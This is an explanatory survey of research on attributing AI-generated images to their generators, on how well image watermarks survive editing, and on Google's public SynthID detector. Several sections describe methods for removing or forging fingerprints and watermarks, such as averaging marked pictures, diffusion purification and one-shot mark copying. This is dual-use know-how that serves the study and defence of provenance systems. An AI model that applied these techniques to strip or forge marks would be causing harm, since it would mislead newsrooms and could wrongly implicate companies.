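Earlier studies often put the accuracy of such methods above 90%, but few had tested them against an attacker. Yao and Juarez (2025) did so for 14 methods in *Smudged Fingerprints*. Four of the methods use pixel values, seven use the spectrum or noise, and three use learned features. The 12 candidate generators were six GANs, three variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress and rebuild images, and three diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. All 12 were trained on the same face photographs and produced 256 × 256 pixel images. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

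The researchers gave attackers different amounts of access:

- *Full access*: the attacker knows the extractor and the classifier completely, as when the detector is open-source or an insider leaks it.
- *Outsider*: the attacker doesn't know the detector but knows which generators are on the list and can collect pictures from them.
- *Ordinary edits*: the attacker knows nothing and simply adds slight noise, blurs, compresses or resizes the picture.

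No attacker had access to a generator's internals. The researchers attacked up to 100 correctly attributed pictures per generator and kept the changes too small to see. Removal succeeded if the method then attributed the picture to any other generator, and forgery succeeded if it attributed the picture to a specific wrong generator that the researchers had chosen at random.

The figures in the table are percentages. The full-access columns show the best result from up to two attacks that use knowledge of the detector. "Resizing" means shrinking a picture to 90% and enlarging it again.

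| What the method measures | Accuracy, no attack | Removal, full access | Removal, outsider | Removal, resizing | Forgery, full access | Forgery, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 98 | 100 | 78 | 49 | 100 | 6 |
| Frequencies in small blocks | 95 | 100 | 93 | 81 | 99 | 14 |
| Neighbouring pixel values | 91 | 98 | 85 | 51 | 52 | 11 |
| Learned frequency features | 90 | 91 | 82 | 76 | 18 | 13 |
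| Deviation from real pictures, learned features | 88 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 10 | 7 |
| Pixel values across colours | 87 | 85 | 85 | 42 | 12 | 10 |
| Deviation from real pictures, frequencies | 84 | 31 | 71 | 69 | 3 | 7 |
| Spectrum averaged over directions | 81 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 58 | 18 |
| Fall-off of the spectrum | 79 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 26 | 26 |
| Noise residue | 67 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 98 | <1 |
| Deviation from real pictures, pixels | 64 | 91 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
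| Repetition within the noise residue | 40 | 100 | 35 | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| Spectrum by radius and angle | 27 | 77 | 15 | 32 | 9 | 3 |
| Over- and underexposed pixels | 24 | 59 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

### Removal

Attackers with full access removed the trace from more than 80% of pictures for 11 of the 14 methods. Attackers without that access removed it from more than half of pictures for nine of the methods.

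The frequency version of the deviation method had an unusually low removal rate under full access, 31%, because the researchers had to approximate the method's calculations, which weakened their attack. Outsiders reached 71% against the same method, and that is the better estimate, since somebody with full access can do everything an outsider can.

Ordinary edits matter more for everyday use. Resizing alone made six methods fail on more than half of the pictures they had attributed correctly, and two methods that use the spectrum failed on nearly all of them. Blurring made five methods fail on more than half. Compression made methods fail on at most 48%, but the researchers used JPEG at quality 95, a light setting. When they varied the strength of the edits for one method, stronger edits generally removed more traces.

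Perceptual hashes such as PDQ easily survive compression and resizing, but model fingerprints lie largely in fine detail, which these edits discard first. The spectral fall-off method reduces a picture to three numbers that describe how quickly its spectrum weakens at the highest frequencies, so it is not surprising that the method failed after resizing.

### Forgery

Forgery worked less often than removal, because removal succeeds if the picture is attributed to any of the 11 wrong generators, while forgery succeeds only if it is attributed to the one the forger chose. Forgers with full access still succeeded more than 97% of the time against four methods, including the most accurate, and about half the time or a little more against two others.

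Outsiders did far worse, with a best rate of 26% and an average of about 9% over the 14 methods. The researchers drew the target at random, so a picture attributed to any wrong generator would match it one time in 11, which is also about 9%. Against eight methods, outsiders did no better than that. These results are weak evidence that an outsider can frame a chosen company, though Yao and Juarez point out that a forger could pick an easy target or design an attack for one method.

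The University of Edinburgh announced in March 2026 that half of the generators were vulnerable to forgery, but didn't define "vulnerable". Yao and Juarez found that, averaged over all methods, the fingerprints of diffusion models and VAEs were harder to remove than those of GANs but easier to imitate. Diffusion models and VAEs make up six of the 12 generators, so they may be the half that the university meant. The pattern varied a great deal between methods, though. One diffusion model, ADM, was much easier to imitate than the others under the two methods that compare pixel values, but not under the rest.

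### Were the most accurate methods the easiest to defeat?

Yao and Juarez describe a trade-off between accuracy and resistance, and the table seems to support this for attacks by outsiders. All nine methods with an accuracy above 70% lost more than half of their pictures, while the five below 70% lost at most 35%.

The pattern disappears among the nine better methods. The two least accurate of them lost nearly every picture to outsiders, while the most accurate lost fewer than six of the others. Low accuracy did not protect methods against attackers with full access either, since two methods with accuracies of 67% and 40% lost every picture. The resistance of the two weakest methods means little, because they named the right generator for only about a quarter of the pictures. In *SPRINT*, a follow-up on the same 12 generators, Yao and Juarez (2025) themselves write that accuracy is not correlated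 with robustness.

There is still reason to expect some tension between accuracy and resistance to attack. To separate 12 generators that all make similar faces, a classifier has to rely on tiny differences, which an attacker can change without anybody noticing. The two middling methods that withstood outsiders rely on sturdier signals. Yao and Juarez think that structured noise residue is hard to erase without knowing how the detector uses it. They suggest that the method that measures deviation in pixels holds up because each generator's pictures form a tight cluster, and an invisible change rarely moves a picture out of it.

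These two middling methods are also better in everyday use than they look. If the attacked pictures are typical, they would name the right generator for 63% and 64% of all pictures after a slight resize, compared with about 50% for the most accurate method. Those rates are too low to support an accusation, but they are higher than those of any other method in the test.

### Hiding what the detector checks

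The follow-up, SPRINT, tries to get both qualities by adding a secret key. For each generator, the key selects 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a picture, and the researchers train a network to predict those values in that generator's pictures. Each network predicts better on pictures from its own generator than on others, so the detector attributes a picture to the generator whose network makes the smallest error. An attacker without the key doesn't know which values the detector checks.

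SPRINT identified the right generator for 99.17% of pictures. Attacks removed the trace from at most about 1% of pictures and forged it in under 0.2%, even though they were allowed to change pictures twice as much as before. SPRINT also distinguished six versions of a single GAN with 98.83% accuracy, although the versions differed only in their training data and how that data was varied. Hiding about half the features of an older method, which reads frequencies in small blocks, worked much less well. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 77%, and outsiders still removed the trace from 92% of pictures.

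The protection depends on keeping the key secret. With 8 of the 32 positions leaked, the removal rate stayed near 1%. It rose to 16% with 16 leaked and 69% with all 32, when the forgery rate was 37%. The attackers also couldn't submit pictures to the real detector and learn from its answers, as they could with any public checking service. As with perceptual hashes, such a service would have to rely partly on limiting queries, and nobody has measured how much that would help here.

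### Beyond twelve face generators

The university warned in its announcement that removing fingerprints makes it difficult to conclude whether an image is AI-generated, but the experiment did not test that. Every picture came from one of the 12 generators, and the methods could only choose among them, so a removal succeeded when the method chose the wrong generator. Yao and Juarez note that such a picture might still be recognisable as synthetic. However, earlier attacks on detectors of AI images support the university's warning. One attack with full access to a detector cut the detector's accuracy from over 99% to nearly zero.

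All the forgeries started from pictures made by another generator, not from real photographs. The test therefore does not show how easily someone could make a genuine photograph of a flood look AI-made. If a detector could choose only between "real" and "AI", though, defenders would lose the advantage that the difficulty of forgery gave them here.

Twelve generators is also a short list. Many more are in use outside the laboratory, along with many slightly modified copies, and their pictures show much more than faces. Fei, Dai and colleagues write in *One for All* that most existing methods can reject pictures from unknown generators but cannot verify that a picture came from a specific generator they were not trained on. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) likewise finds that existing methods scale poorly to new generators, and proposes searching for similar traces instead of classifying.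 SPRINT needs a separate network for every generator, and Yao and Juarez recommend it for auditing a known set, for example to check whether a company still runs the version it claims to.

### Pairing traces with watermarks

Yao and Juarez conclude that existing methods are not ready for forensic work, where the people under investigation have good reason to tamper with the evidence. They want developers to state which attackers a method should withstand and to test it against them. They also see promise in making the noise and deviation methods more accurate, training the learned ones on attacked pictures, and combining the two kinds of method.

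They also recommend pairing model fingerprints with watermarks. A checker would rely on the watermark when there is one and on the model fingerprint otherwise. This makes sense for open-source and older generators, which often have no watermark, and for pictures whose watermark did not survive editing. But somebody who wants to blame a company for a picture can leave out the watermark and forge only the fingerprint of the company's generator. To guard against this, a checker would have to know which generators watermark everything they make, and treat a picture with such a generator's fingerprint but no watermark as suspect.

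## Image watermarks: tests of AI editing and of copying a mark to another picture

A company can strengthen its watermark, unlike the traces in the Edinburgh tests, and a stronger mark usually survives more edits. Whether somebody can copy the mark onto a different picture is a separate question, which researchers have tested far less often.

### Writing and reading a mark

Most companies add the mark after the generator finishes the picture. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) explains that marks built into the generation process are hard to fit into existing systems. Adding the mark afterwards works when the company runs the generator on its own servers, but anyone who runs an open generator on their own computer can skip the step.

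Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, describe the usual design, in which two neural networks are trained together. An encoder $E$ takes a picture $x$ and a message $t$ of $n$ bits and produces a marked picture $w = E(x, t)$. A decoder $D$ takes any picture and outputs $n$ bits. Training damages the marked picture with compression, blur or noise before it reaches the decoder, so the encoder learns to write messages that survive and the decoder learns to read damaged copies. Training also penalises visible differences between $x$ and $w$.

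The *bit accuracy* of a picture is the share of decoded bits that agree with the message. Since the decoder outputs $n$ bits whatever it receives, an unmarked picture gets about half of them right by luck. The check therefore accepts a picture as marked only if at least $k$ of the $n$ bits agree. If the bits decoded from an unmarked picture behave like coin flips, the chance of a false match is

$$2^{-n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}.$$

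If a detector requires 71 matching bits out of 100, it wrongly identifies about one unmarked picture in 62,000 as watermarked. If it requires 147 out of 256, the rate is about one in 100. A bit accuracy therefore means little without the message length. About 1.8% of unmarked pictures would match at least 61% of a 100-bit message by chance, but practically none would match 83% of a 256-bit message.

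A company can also mark the noise from which a diffusion model starts. Tree-Ring, a method from 2023, puts a pattern of rings into the spectrum of that noise, while Gaussian Shading encodes bits in the noise. To check a picture, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then compares it with the pattern. Researchers call such marks *latent watermarks*, after the compressed "latent" form these models use for pictures. The starting noise influences which objects appear and where, so a latent watermark can change a picture far more than an overlay can, without anyone noticing.

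### Why noise defeats faint marks

A mark that nobody can see has to be small, and Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved that this limits every possible detector. They considered somebody who adds random noise to a picture and then cleans it with a diffusion model, which is known as diffusion purification. Let $e_0$ be the share of marked pictures that the detector misses after this treatment, and $e_1$ the share of unmarked pictures that it wrongly accepts after the same treatment. Then

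$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; 1 - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;W(R,F)}{2\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha)}}\right).$$

$R$ is the distribution of unmarked pictures and $F$ is the distribution of marked ones. The Wasserstein distance, $W(R,F)$, is the smallest average change to the pixels that would turn one distribution into the other, so it measures the size of the mark. The number $\bar\alpha$ describes how much of the picture remains after noise is added, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (only noise). The error function, erf, rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from 0.

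The bound is easier to read in terms of $r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,W/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}$, the size of the mark relative to the noise. Noise turns each picture into a bell-shaped cloud of possible results, and the clouds for a marked and an unmarked picture lie about $r$ standard deviations apart. Where they overlap, no detector can tell for certain which picture a result came from. The two errors add up to at least 0.62 at $r = 1$ and at least 0.05 at $r = 4$. The bound holds for any cleaning method, because the cleaning model receives only the noisy version and can't restore the lost distinction. It doesn't guarantee that the cleaned picture still looks like the original.

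In the theorem, $e_1$ is the share of unmarked pictures that pass after somebody has added noise to them. Saberi and colleagues call it the spoofing error, which makes the theorem sound like a trade-off between removal and forgery, though nobody is trying to copy a mark. In practice a company will set its threshold so that almost no unmarked picture passes. Nearly all of the error then comes from missing marked pictures, and at $r = 1$ the detector misses at least 62% of them. In the experiments too, purification lowered detectors' scores on marked pictures but did not consistently raise them on unmarked ones.

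On 100 ImageNet photographs, purification brought the AUROC of several faint watermarks below 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tree-Ring resisted purification well. It changes pictures so much that $W$ is large and the right-hand side of the bound is close to zero. The bound is also not useful for StegaStamp, which hides a message in a fairly strong overlay, but heavier noise defeated that watermark.

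A mark that escapes the bound can still be defeated. Saberi and colleagues also attacked Tree-Ring without access to its detector. They collected Tree-Ring pictures, trained their own classifier to recognise them, and used it to find small changes that would mislead the real detector. This lowered Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14, meaning the detector usually scored marked pictures lower than unmarked ones.

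### AI editing without an attacker

Many people now edit pictures by describing the change they want, and the editing model redraws much of the image. *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tests whether latent watermarks survive such edits when nobody is trying to remove them. Lee and Cho tested eight watermarks with five editors: Prompt-to-Prompt, a variant of it for real photographs, InfEdit, and FlowEdit on two image models. Each combination covered 100 source captions and five kinds of edit, including swapping an object, changing the style and replacing the background. They then applied seven ordinary distortions, such as JPEG compression, blur and brightness changes, to each edited picture, one at a time.

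The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector still found the mark. Each range runs from the worst result to the best across the five editors, at the study's main settings.

| Watermark | After the edit | After the edit and one distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80 | 36–47 |
| ZoDiac | 99–100 | 82–91 |
| PRC | 99–100 | 80–93 |
| HSTR | 100 | 93–97 |
| HSQR | 100 | 99–100 |
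| TAG-WM | 100 | 100 |
| T2SMark | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian Shading | 100 | 100 |

Editing alone did much damage to only one of the eight watermarks, Tree-Ring. The other seven differed clearly only after distortions such as compression and blur, so all seven would have looked nearly perfect in a test that stopped after the edit.

Repeated editing weakened the watermarks more than detection rates alone show. After five InfEdit edits in a row, Tree-Ring's detection rate fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the other watermarks stayed at 100%. Lee and Cho also measured the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures, in standard deviations. In the six methods for which this measure was informative, a single edit shrank the gap to 56–70% of its original size. Detection stayed at 100% only because the gap had been wide to begin with. Strengthening the mark widened the gap that remained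 after editing but reduced image quality somewhat.

These rates depend on a lenient threshold. Lee and Cho aimed to accept 1% of unmarked pictures, but on 500 fresh ones the real rate ranged from 0.8% to 3.4%, depending on the watermark. At 1%, a platform that checked a million real photographs would wrongly label 10,000 of them. With a threshold meant to accept only one unmarked picture in a million, Gaussian Shading's detector still found the mark in 99% or more of the pictures, averaged over the edited and the distorted versions. Tree-Ring's detection rate fell to between 25% and 36% on the same average when its threshold accepted none of the unmarked test pictures.

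*TetherMark* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six marks that companies add after generation, a type the benchmark did not include, on photographs of 240 products and found that each had its own weak point. VINE survived at least 97% of the AI edits that changed a product's material or style or redrew it, but when somebody cut the product out and put it on a new background, its detector found the mark in 2% of pictures. Pixel Seal survived a new background at least 92% of the time but lost 16% to 20% of its marks when an AI altered the product itself.

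A high survival rate is also not always desirable. If someone uses an AI editor to turn the flooded street into a burning one, a surviving mark still attributes the picture to the company whose generator made the flood. That is acceptable if the checker only wants to know whether AI was involved, but misleading if the mark is supposed to mean that the company's generator produced this scene. Lee and Cho distinguish a mark's survival from the authenticity of the content.

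### Deliberate removal and the traces it leaves

An older watermark can be harder to erase than a modern one. Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken Arrows, from 2008, with two recent neural watermarks, Video Seal and TrustMark, on 200 photographs. They made all the marks equally faint and set every detector to mistake about one unmarked picture in a million for a marked one. Broken Arrows uses a secret key to turn a picture into a vector in a 128-dimensional space, and counts the picture as marked if the vector is close enough to one of 50 secret directions. The neural decoders have no such key, so anyone with a copy of the decoder has everything needed to attack the mark.

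The researchers used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) to measure how much an attacker had to change a picture. A drop of 20 decibels (dB) means pixel changes ten times as large. Attackers who knew everything about the detector could erase the modern marks at around 60 dB, a change about as small as the rounding of pixel values. They needed changes about ten times as large to erase Broken Arrows, even though they had the key. Attackers who could only submit pictures and get a yes or no from the detector needed changes more than five times as large for Broken Arrows as for the modern marks.

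The advantage disappeared when attackers had no access to the detector and only processed the picture. In that test, Video Seal did slightly better. Passing pictures through a neural compressor damaged Broken Arrows more than the modern marks. Gesny and Giboulot left out cropping and rotation, and they tested only whether a mark was present, whereas the modern designs aim to carry long messages. They argue that anybody can easily copy a modern mark once its detector is public, but they tested only erasing marks.

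People who remove a watermark usually want the picture to pass as an ordinary one, so Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, tested whether removal itself leaves traces. They trained a separate detector to recognise the output of each of six published removal methods. At a target of 1% false alarms, every detector recognised at least 99% of the pictures. They then tested five of the methods on 150 marked pictures each. Only one of the 750 resulting pictures had lost its mark, still resembled the original and got past the detector.

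Their detectors had an easier task than a newsroom would, because each was built to detect a removal method known in advance. Ordinary compression also hid some of the evidence. For UnMarker, the removal method they studied most closely, the detection rate at 1% false alarms was 93% after moderate JPEG compression and 75% after stronger compression. At a stricter limit of 0.1% false alarms, even moderate compression cut the rate from 98% to 28%. In another test, small extra changes let 99.97% of pictures evade an existing detector, though a newly trained detector recognised them.

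Goonatilake and Ateniese also constructed an idealised remover that would leave no trace, so the traces are not inevitable. A trace shows only that somebody has processed the picture in a certain way. It does not restore the lost message or identify the generator.

### Copying a mark that is the same on every picture

A claim about a picture's origin depends on how often the watermark check accepts forgeries, which robustness tests do not measure, as *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) points out. According to *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026), the report on Google's SynthID-Image is the only one on a modern watermark of this type that specifically discusses security.

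Some watermarks add nearly the same pattern to every picture. Averaging many marked pictures reveals the pattern, which is also how Marra and colleagues found the fixed noise pattern of a generator. Anyone who knows the pattern can subtract it from a marked picture or add it to an unmarked one, without learning how the detector works.

In *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* (2024), Yang, Ci and colleagues tested twelve image watermarks by averaging marked pictures to estimate the watermark's pattern, then subtracting it. This removed marks that hardly depend on the picture, including Tree-Ring, whose AUROC fell to 0.24. Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy fell to 56%, though subtracting its strong pattern visibly damaged the pictures. Marks that adapt to each picture's content kept accuracy above 95%. To test forgery, the researchers added the Tree-Ring pattern to unmarked pictures,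 and the detector accepted all of them. With 500 marked pictures averaged, the scores of forged and genuinely marked pictures overlapped, so no threshold could have separated them.

Tree-Ring withstands blur, noise and diffusion purification, so those tests had not revealed its weakness to averaging. A company can make averaging harder by using several patterns. When the researchers' collection contained three patterns, Tree-Ring's AUROC after removal was above 0.7, compared with less than 0.2 for a single pattern. Yang and colleagues regard this as a mitigation and recommend marks that adapt to the picture.

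### Copying from a single picture

Adapting the mark was not enough to prevent copying. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, a study from Meta, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) copied marks using a single marked picture, without access to the encoder or the decoder. They trained a model to recognise artificial disturbances in photographs, using no real watermarks. They then used the model to estimate the mark on a picture and added the estimate to an unrelated one.

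They measured success by the average bit accuracy of 100 forged pictures, for which chance is 50%:

| Watermark | Message length (bits) | Bit accuracy of forged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 32 | 100% |
| MBRS | 256 | 83% |
| Video Seal | 256 | 83% |
| TrustMark | 100 | 61% |

Matching 83% of the bits in a 256-bit message would pass almost any threshold. The TrustMark result would not, because many unmarked pictures match 61% of 100 bits by chance. The forgeries lowered image quality somewhat, to an average PSNR of 31 dB, compared with about 43 dB for genuine TrustMark marking.

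Video Seal adapts its mark to each picture, which protected it against averaging but not against this attack. Souček and colleagues attribute the difference between Video Seal and TrustMark to their decoders. Video Seal's decoder mostly ignores the picture and reads the same message from any picture that carries the mark. TrustMark's decoder uses both the mark and the picture, which may be why a copied mark becomes unreadable in another picture. Souček and colleagues recommend training decoders to reject marks copied from other pictures.

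Wei and colleagues later found TrustMark much easier to forge with the same attack. The check accepted 80% of their pictures with a copied TrustMark. They used a particular version of TrustMark and their own threshold, and they copied marks only between photographs of the same type of product, such as two wristwatches. A decoder that depends on the picture may be easier to fool when the two pictures are alike. We can't tell from either study which of these differences matters.

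Latent watermarks are not overlays, so they need a different attack, but one picture can be enough for that too. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that a published attack using a single leaked picture brought the AUROC of Gaussian Shading and ZoDiac below 0.1. The attack's forgery version made unmarked AI pictures pass as marked with an AUROC of nearly 1. Both watermarks had survived almost every AI edit in Lee and Cho's benchmark.

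### Robust training can make forgery easier

Zhang and colleagues measured how robust training affects forgery. They trained two watermarks with and without simulated damage, then copied marks from a single picture as before, without knowing the message. The table shows the average bit accuracy of the forged pictures for 100-bit messages.

| Watermark and test pictures | Ordinary training | Robust training |
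|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, everyday photographs | 68% | 95% |
| StegaStamp, faces | 83% | 100% |
| HiDDeN, everyday photographs | 53% | 63% |
| HiDDeN, faces | 55% | 69% |

When a mark is copied to a new picture, that picture's content acts as noise on top of the message. Training a decoder to read through noise therefore also trains it to read copied marks. The encoder also learns to write the message more strongly, which leaves more of it for a forger to copy. The size of the effect depends on the design. With HiDDeN, the forged pictures stayed far from a full match even after robust training.

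Robust training also made the secret message easier to recover. A forger who could use the company's marking service recovered 97% of the bits of a StegaStamp message on everyday photographs after robust training, compared with 83% after ordinary training.

The researchers tried adding a training goal that penalises the encoder if the message can be read from the difference between the marked picture and the original. This helped only a little. When the forger had 30 marked pictures, bit accuracy on robustly trained StegaStamp fell from 99% to 95% for everyday photographs and from 100% to 95% for faces. A forged picture with 95 of 100 correct bits would still pass. According to Zhang and colleagues, using a different message for each picture would not solve the problem either, since a forger can copy a single picture's message along with its mark.

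### Marks that depend on the picture

A checker could reject copied marks if each mark described the picture it belongs to. *SEAL* (2025) derives the pattern of a latent watermark from the picture's meaning. In a test on 100 pictures, no attempt to transfer the mark to unrelated content succeeded, although a forger might do better with a picture of similar meaning, according to the paper. *MetaSeal* (2025) puts a digitally signed description into the pixels, so anyone can check it without a secret detector.

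Both depend on software that judges what a picture shows, and forgers can mislead it. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) cites attacks that manipulate automatic captions and one that bypasses SEAL's check. A description is also coarse. "A flooded street with parked cars" fits thousands of photographs, and it still fits the company's own picture after somebody changes the date on the street sign. *PGID* (2026) notes that binding the mark to the picture's meaning doesn't prevent removal either.

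Wei and colleagues tested how much this coarseness matters by copying marks between 240 pairs of different products of the same type and counting how many copies each check accepted. They copied the marks with Souček and colleagues' attack and with WMCopier, which learns what marked pictures look like. Their own method, TetherMark, ties the mark to one registered picture. It combines a robust message with a second check, which uses a secret key to select regions of the product and compares them with a stored record of the original. This check tracks the regions when an edit moves or redraws the product. A picture passes only if both checks succeed.

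| Watermark | Edited originals accepted | Copies accepted, Souček's attack | Copies accepted, WMCopier | PSNR of marked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark | 89% | 80% | 91% | 43.5 dB |
| Pixel Seal | 90% | 85% | 85% | 48.9 dB |
| Robust-Wide | 80% | 100% | 99% | 41.9 dB |
| WAM | 77% | 83% | 96% | 40.1 dB |
| SWIFT | 74% | 78% | 90% | 41.0 dB |
| VINE | 70% | 85% | 98% | 34.2 dB |
| TetherMark | 92% | 9% | 16% | 32.9 dB |

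SWIFT embeds a description of the picture's meaning. Its check accepted most of the pictures with copied marks, since a description of one watch also fits another. TetherMark accepted far fewer of these. It also accepted the most edited originals, partly because it contains two messages, VINE's and WAM's, and needs only one to be readable.

However, the second check makes TetherMark reject more genuine pictures after some AI edits, which the average doesn't show. When an AI redrew the product or changed its material or style, TetherMark accepted between 85% and 93% of the genuine pictures, compared with 94% to 96% for TrustMark and at least 97% for VINE. Another experiment found a close trade-off between resisting copying and surviving edits. Replacing the secret regions with a fixed grid cut the accepted copies to 2% for Souček's attack and 4% for WMCopier, but it also cut the share of genuine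 pictures accepted after a change of material from 85% to 58%.

TetherMark also made the most visible changes to the pictures of any watermark in the test. It needs a private record of about 614 kilobytes for each picture, so a company with a million pictures would have to store about 614 gigabytes. A checker also has to know which record to use. TetherMark therefore loses one of the main advantages of a watermark over a registry, which is that nobody has to store anything about each picture.

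The mark protects only the product, not the whole scene. Wei and colleagues designed it to accept new backgrounds, which it did 89% to 94% of the time, so somebody could move a registered object into a misleading setting and the mark would usually still pass. Their hardest test used forged pictures optimised against a different, public check, and TetherMark accepted 5 of 60. They did not test attacks that involve submitting pictures to TetherMark's own check and learning from the results.

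## Google's SynthID: a watermark whose detector is open to the public

Since 7 October 2026, anyone who signs in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account has been able to upload an image, video or audio recording to a website to check whether it carries SynthID, Google's watermark. Google had previously given this detector only to selected journalists, media professionals and researchers. Any newsroom can now check a suspicious picture, and anyone who tries to remove the watermark can check whether they succeeded.

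### One mark for many generators

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which announced the image version in August 2023. The mark is in the pixels of images and video, and in the frequencies of audio. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the image version works. Like TrustMark and Video Seal, it has an encoder that slightly alters a finished picture and a decoder that checks for the alteration.

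Google chose this design because it runs many generators and keeps replacing them. A mark built into the generation process belongs to one model, so Google would have needed a separate detector for each model or one trained to cover them all. Checking such a mark can also require running a diffusion process backwards, which is slow. Gowal and colleagues expect that detectors will eventually check most of what people share on the web, so the decoder has to use little compute.

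Training adjusts the encoder $f$ and the decoder $g$ together to solve

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big] \quad \text{subject to } d(x,f(x)) \le \epsilon.$$

$x$ is a picture, $\tau$ is a random edit such as a crop or a compression, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The label $+1$ means "marked" and $-1$ means "not marked". The condition on the right keeps the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked picture below a limit $\epsilon$. The second term applies edits to unmarked pictures too, so the decoder learns not to mistake a badly compressed ordinary photograph for a marked one.

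SynthID's decoder computes a separate score for whether a picture is watermarked, rather than counting matching bits. It reads the message, which Gowal and colleagues call the payload, only when somebody needs it. The payload can identify the model or the customer behind a picture. In SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, it is 136 bits long.

Reading the whole payload is harder than detecting the watermark. After random everyday edits, SynthID-O's decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If bit errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly in only about 57% of pictures. Errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged pictures, which would make the true share higher. Google can also repeat information within the payload to correct some errors.

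Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, reports that Google has watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, along with 240,000 years of audio. This content comes from Google's Gemini, Imagen, Veo and Lyria models. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, and Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use it. Google says the detector will cover Apple "soon".

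By Google's count, it had marked a little over 100 billion images and videos with SynthID by May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). The total has therefore grown by more than half a billion a day since Google's earlier count. People request about one million checks a day, so Google marks several hundred items for each check.

### What Google measured and what it withheld

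Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven other watermarks. To test whether people notice the marks, they showed raters 1,000 generated pictures, with and without each mark, and asked them to look for flaws. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws. To measure robustness, they applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, first at random strengths and then at the harshest strength they considered reasonable. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly identified 0.1% of unmarked pictures as marked, on average, after the harshest edits.

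The table gives the percentage of marked pictures that four of the eight detectors recognised. Where the paper gives a narrow range, the table shows its midpoint.

| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 100.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 72.5 |
| All 30, harshest strength | 99.7 | 83.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| Noise, harshest | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
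| Spatial changes such as rotation, harshest | 100.0 | 76.0 | 51.7 | 15.6 |
| Several edits combined, harshest | 98.1 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

SynthID-O missed about 2 in 10,000 marked pictures after random edits and 28 in 10,000 after the harshest ones. It outperforms other watermarks most on spatial changes and combinations of edits, which are common and defeat most of the other watermarks.

Google's researchers developed this list of edits while building SynthID, though, so they presumably trained their watermark on much the same changes, whereas the makers of the other watermarks had used their own lists. The comparison is good evidence that SynthID-O survives everyday edits, but weaker evidence that it would beat a rival trained on the same list. It also includes no figures for AI editing. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to some weak tools that regenerate an image, but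 not how robust. Neither Lee and Cho nor Wei and colleagues included SynthID in their tests of AI editing.

All these figures describe the partner variant. Google has not published results for the model it uses to mark its own output, and the paper's experiments do not cover forgery. Gowal and colleagues explain that the mark depends on the picture, and that training penalises marks that still work when moved to another picture. This is the right aim, but Souček and colleagues copied Video Seal's marks even though those also adapt to each picture, so a forgery rate for SynthID would be more informative than the design goal.

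### How the detector decides

The decoder's score needs a threshold, and Gowal and colleagues criticise the usual way of choosing one, which treats the decoded bits of an unmarked picture as coin flips. Real bits don't behave that way. They propose comparing each picture with a stock of $n$ unmarked pictures instead:

$$p_0(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high as } x}{n+1}.$$

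If the detector reports a mark only when $p_0(x)$ is at most 0.1%, it will wrongly report one in at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures. With a stock of 9,999, this means it reports a mark only if no more than 9 pictures in the stock score at least as high as the upload. A false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a stock of at least 999,999 pictures, because $p_0$ can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. The guarantee holds for uploads that resemble the stock. If Google's stock contained few photographs that had gone through a phone's automatic enhancement and then a messaging app, the real rate for such photographs could be higher.

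The same calculation with a set of marked pictures shows whether a score is too low for a marked one. When the two comparisons don't give a clear answer, the detector can abstain. Google's Gemini app sometimes gives an unclear result. The app's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, lists two common reasons, which are that the picture has too little detail to hold a mark or that the AI edit was too small. The public website offers only "detected" and "not detected", and Google defines the latter as the absence of a confident signal, so unclear cases would count as "not detected".

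### The website and its limits

The website accepts 20 file formats. For an image it reports only whether there is a mark, while for video and audio it also shows which segments contain one. Google deletes the uploaded file once the result is ready but keeps an identifying signature of it for 24 hours. Google also sets daily limits and forbids automated bulk checks. The Gemini app has its own quota of about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files in any 24 hours.

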